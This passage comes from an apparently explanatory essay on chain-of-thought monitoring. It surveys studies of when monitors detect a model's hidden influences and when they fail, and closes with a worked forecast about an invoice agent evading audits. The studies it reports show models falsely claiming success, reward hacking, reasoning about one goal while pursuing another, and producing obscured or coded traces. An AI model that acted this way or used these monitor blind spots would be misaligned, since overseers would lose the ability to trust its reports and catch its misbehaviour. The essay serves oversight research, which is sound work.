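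Part of the decline might come from the monitor. Xiong and colleagues treat the score as a property of the model that wrote the trace, whereas Guan and colleagues stress that it also depends on the monitor. The main monitor here was Qwen2.5-32B, which may have struggled to follow a long attempt at a large puzzle. In METR's experiment, by contrast, o3 recognised nearly every use of a clue.

Xiong and colleagues also examined the models' attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. As training raised the monitorability scores, the models attended more to the prompt, while the answer's attention to the trace tended to fall. The researchers warn that a model might score well because it keeps attending to the prompt, including the hint, even if its answer doesn't depend on its reasoning. However, when they changed the conclusion of a trace, the 4-billion-parameter model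 was more likely to change its answer at the stages of training where its monitorability score was also high. This pattern was less consistent in the smaller model.

### The task may need working out when the behaviour doesn't

For a forecast, the important question is whether the model has to work out the behaviour that the monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before:

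| Level | What the trace is necessary for | Example in a diagnosis task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could name the disease immediately |
| 1 | The answer | The model must convert laboratory values, but can take account of age in one forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the watched influence | Age slightly alters many steps of the reasoning |
| 3 | A run of consecutive passes mainly about that influence | The model must reason at length about age |

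They found failures at the first three levels. Even at the last level, where they expect monitoring to become reliable, the model might write unrelated text while it computes.

Flaky-tools, one of OpenAI's tests, is a clear case of a hard task with an easy lie. The model gets a job that it can't complete because its tools fail or vital information is missing, and it misbehaves if it claims success or hides the failure. Monitors missed many of these lies, although they caught most misbehaviour in the other outcome-property tests. Guan and colleagues point out that the model only has to say that it did the work, which probably takes no written reasoning.

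Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, varied the influence while keeping the task the same. Seven reasoning models made everyday choices after reading an irrelevant detail. For example, a model choosing a flight might read that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. When the detail changed the choice, a monitor detected its influence only 16% of the time. When the user instead told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so, detection rose to 62%, because the instruction tended to appear in the trace.

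They then hid the detail in a chain of facts. In a simplified example, one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and that second company once paid a fine for withholding wages. The actual chains were longer and scattered through the prompt, and tests confirmed that the models needed written reasoning to connect the facts. For the remarks that could be put in this form, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Making the influence itself hard to process therefore helped a great deal, but the monitor still missed about half the cases.

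Making only the question hard did not help the monitor. In another experiment, the models answered expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which they scored between 7% and 31% and did substantially better with a reasoning trace. The prompt contained solved examples whose correct answers were all in the same position, which led models to pick that position. For six of the seven models, the monitor detected this influence in only 5% of the changed answers.

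### What the task leaves out

For the seventh model, Grok 3 Mini, the monitor caught the pattern's influence in 75% of changed answers. The questions and the pattern were the same, so the difference must come from the model, most likely from its propensity to mention such influences in its reasoning. This propensity can also vary with the subject. When the models chose a software library for a coding job, the monitor detected the influence of a passing remark 93% of the time, although the models could presumably have used the remark without writing about it.

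A developer can weaken this habit by accident. Duzan and Cooper Stickland added a seemingly sensible guard against bias, an instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. The remarks changed the models' everyday choices almost as often as before, but detection fell from 16% to 5%. In the coding task, telling models to treat non-technical context as background noise cut detection from 93% to 57%, and no property of the task would have predicted either drop.

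Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared twelve models and found no simple relationship between how well a model can control its trace and how easy it is to monitor, even though a model that can't follow instructions about its reasoning should find it harder to hide anything. Models that were better at adding things to their traces, or at writing them in another style, tended to be easier to monitor. On some tests, models that were better at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor.

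Training can also change what a model writes about a task, even when the task stays the same. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing tests and penalises any mention of cheating in its trace. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the model gets the most reward by cheating without writing about it. A reward for writing the trace in capital letters wouldn't cause this problem, because the model could still describe a plan to cheat. A developer can therefore ask before training whether a trace could get a high reward while describing the work that gets the output rewarded. If it couldn't, the two rewards conflict, and earlier work that Yan and Hewitt cite found that such conflicts can make traces obscure.

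The damage may stay narrow. Guan and colleagues trained one model to avoid three topics in its traces, including cheating, and saw a small decline in only one of their 13 evaluations. They rewarded another model for making its later actions hard to predict from its trace, and it became much harder to monitor overall. Its traces got shorter, and some were eventually just a single filler word such as "Weasel".

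However, a trace can become less monitorable even when it isn't rewarded directly. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only the output, but for something other than what the prompt requested. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model was asked to judge two equally good responses and earned more for preferring the one by Gemini. In the third, it was rewarded for writing code that passed some tests but failed others.

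By the end of training, the models did what the incorrect reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of those cases. Models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Exceeding a limit or favouring a name takes no calculation, so the retrieval hypothesis would have predicted poor monitoring there, but not that training could make the models reason about one goal while pursuing another.

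Yan and Hewitt partly repaired this without knowing the correct reward in advance. They had another language model infer from the training record what the reward seemed to favour, then added that description to the prompt during training. The models began to mention the real aim in their traces, which raised one monitorability score by 24 points and another by 42. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also reports restoring much of the monitorability that models had lost through compressed traces or pressure from a monitor. It attributes the loss to poor transfer, because training keeps whatever helps the model produce a good output, which may not be what a monitor needs.

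Ordinary training choices also affect how well monitoring works. Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Its average score was 0.39 after easy problems and 0.21 after hard ones. Letting it write up to 8,192 tokens during training instead of 4,096 lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. So, at least in a model this small, allowing more reasoning during training can make monitoring harder, even though allowing more when the model is in use can help a monitor.

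### When the monitor can't use what is there

A trace can help a monitor only if it contains information about the output that the prompt doesn't already provide. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) writes the amount of this information as *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*), where *X* is the prompt, *Z* the trace and *O* the output. It measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, given the prompt. A positive value is necessary for monitoring to work but not sufficient, since a real monitor may fail to use information that an ideal one would.

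Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues collected nine tasks that expose this gap. In one, the monitor reads part of a mathematical trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To establish the right answer, the researchers let the model continue 50 times from the same point and kept only the cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. The monitor, GPT-5.2, nearly always predicted that the reasoning would end soon, which was true only half the time. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states did far better, and so did one that used only word frequencies, so the trace contained useful information that the monitor failed to use.

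In other tasks, the monitor must judge whether a user's opinion swayed the model. Given a few examples, it scored 0.83 on moral dilemmas but only about chance on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. When the hints came from a professor, a monitor without examples scored 0.77 on academic questions and 0.46 on everyday physical reasoning. According to *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on these tasks, human reviewers often did no better than chance either.

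The researchers chose tasks on which monitors do badly, so these results don't give a typical failure rate. But they mean that a forecast has to be made for a specific monitor, and that a monitor's score on one subject may not carry over to another.

### Cheap checks on a trace

A developer can also test the traces themselves without knowing which misbehaviour to look for. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three measures. Each compares the probability that the model gives its answer after the original trace, *p*, with the probability after some change, *q*:

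- **Necessity** removes the trace.
- **Paraphrasability** rewords the trace without changing its meaning.
- **Substantivity** replaces the trace with one of the same length about an unrelated problem.

The formula for necessity and substantivity is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

A value near 1 means the change made the answer much less likely, and a value near 0 means it made little difference. If an answer has a probability of 0.90 with the trace and 0.05 without it, necessity is about 0.93. Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so it is negative when rewording makes the answer less likely.

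The pattern across the three measures suggests what is wrong:

| Kind of trace | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Uses a hidden code | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Filler that gives the model time to compute | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Justifies an answer already reached | Near 0 | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

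To test these measures, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different fault. One wrote its steps in a code, another wrote about an unrelated problem, and a third received the answer in advance and wrote a justification for it. On three kinds of puzzle, each measure detected the fault it was designed for. The signal from rewording was strongest early in training and sometimes faded later, so a single check at the end could miss coded reasoning.

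The formula can mislead when the model is almost certain of the answer even without the trace. If the answer has a probability of 0.99 with the trace and 0.95 without it, necessity comes out at about 0.67, although the trace barely changes the probability. Checking the two probabilities as well is safer. Liu and colleagues also caution that removing or replacing a trace may disrupt a model's output simply because the input is unlike its training data.

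None of the three measures tests disclosure, so a trace could pass all of them and still omit something that influenced the answer. Follow-up questions are more useful for finding such omissions. OpenAI, for example, asked models whether they had meaningfully used a hint, and gave the monitor the new trace that the model wrote before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the original trace was short. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less, so the models evidently revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

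### A worked forecast

The following forecast is an illustration. Nobody has run either task, and the percentages are guesses based on the experiments above.

In the first task, a shopping assistant recommends one of two popular phones, and the developer wants to know whether an irrelevant remark about one manufacturer swayed the choice. In the second, an agent uses four accounts to pay a list of new invoices. The developer wants to know whether it splits payments to keep every account's daily total just below the amount that triggers an audit.

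| Property | Recommending a phone | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the item | High, since the training text contains many such comparisons | Low, since the invoices are new |
| Accuracy without a trace | Nearly as good as with one | About 10% |
| Serial steps | One or two | About 20 |
| Changing state | None | Totals change with every payment |
| Does the watched behaviour need working out? | No | Yes, the agent must track totals and choose amounts |
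| Forecast share of cases detected | 15% | 75% |

The first figure is based on the 16% that Duzan and Cooper Stickland found for remarks that changed everyday choices. The second is halfway between their 51% for chains of facts and METR's near-perfect detection of clues. Both estimates are for a capable monitor that raises few false alarms and a model whose training didn't penalise candid traces.

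Suppose the developer instead wants to know whether the invoice agent falsely claims to have checked the receipts. The first four properties stay the same, and the agent still needs its trace to pay the invoices correctly. But it can tell this lie without working anything out, so the forecast should drop, perhaps to 20%. Monitoring could work much better on an agent with a strong propensity to write down its intentions, as it did on Grok 3 Mini.

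The first four properties still matter because they help show whether the model could carry out the monitored behaviour without writing out its reasoning. A developer can estimate all five before reading any traces. Accuracy on new variants of a problem indicates how much the model has memorised. Making the model answer immediately gives its accuracy without a trace, and longer versions of the problem show how many steps it can manage. If the task involves a value that changes, the developer can count the changes since the text last stated it.

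The developer can test the watched behaviour in the same way, by openly asking the model to choose amounts that stay below the audit limit, with and without a trace. If it succeeds without one, the 75% is too optimistic. Duzan and Cooper Stickland used a similar test to set the length of their chains. Six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. The invoice forecast would therefore have to be lower for a stronger model.

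### How to score such forecasts

A fair test would fix the forecasts before anyone sees the results and would use tasks and models that weren't used to develop the method. Holding back individual questions isn't enough, as the drop from moral dilemmas to sarcasm shows. The test should also include both hard and easy tasks, each with behaviours that do and don't need working out. Otherwise, it couldn't show whether the difficulty of the task or the need to work out the behaviour matters.

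One simple score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. If the monitor in the example detected 10% of the swayed recommendations and 50% of the split payments, the errors would be

(0.15 − 0.10)² = 0.0025 and (0.75 − 0.50)² = 0.0625

with an average of 0.0325. This means little without a comparison. Someone who ignored the task and forecast 45% both times would have an average error of 0.0625, so knowing the task would have roughly halved the error. The researchers would have to fix the rate of false alarms in advance, since a monitor can detect more by flagging more.

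Each task also needs enough cases. With 50 cases and a true detection rate of 50%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 7 percentage points. Even 50 cases can be hard to collect, as the student who tested hints on school mathematics found.

No published study appears to have scored forecasts of this kind on unseen tasks and models, though some have tested parts of the idea. Dhoot found that silent decoding ability hardly predicted concealment, which counts against relying on a model's accuracy without a reasoning trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found that detection rose when the model had to work out the influence, but didn't forecast by how much. Ivanova and colleagues scored monitors on unfamiliar data, and forecasts could be scored the same way.

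Xiong and colleagues found that as their models changed during training, monitorability in science, coding and general questions tended to rise and fall together, though mathematics followed less closely. A developer could therefore measure a model on a few tasks and assume that it will be about as easy to monitor on the next. This assumption seems a harder baseline to beat than a constant guess. If predictions based on the five properties can't improve on it, it would be better to test monitors directly on each new task.
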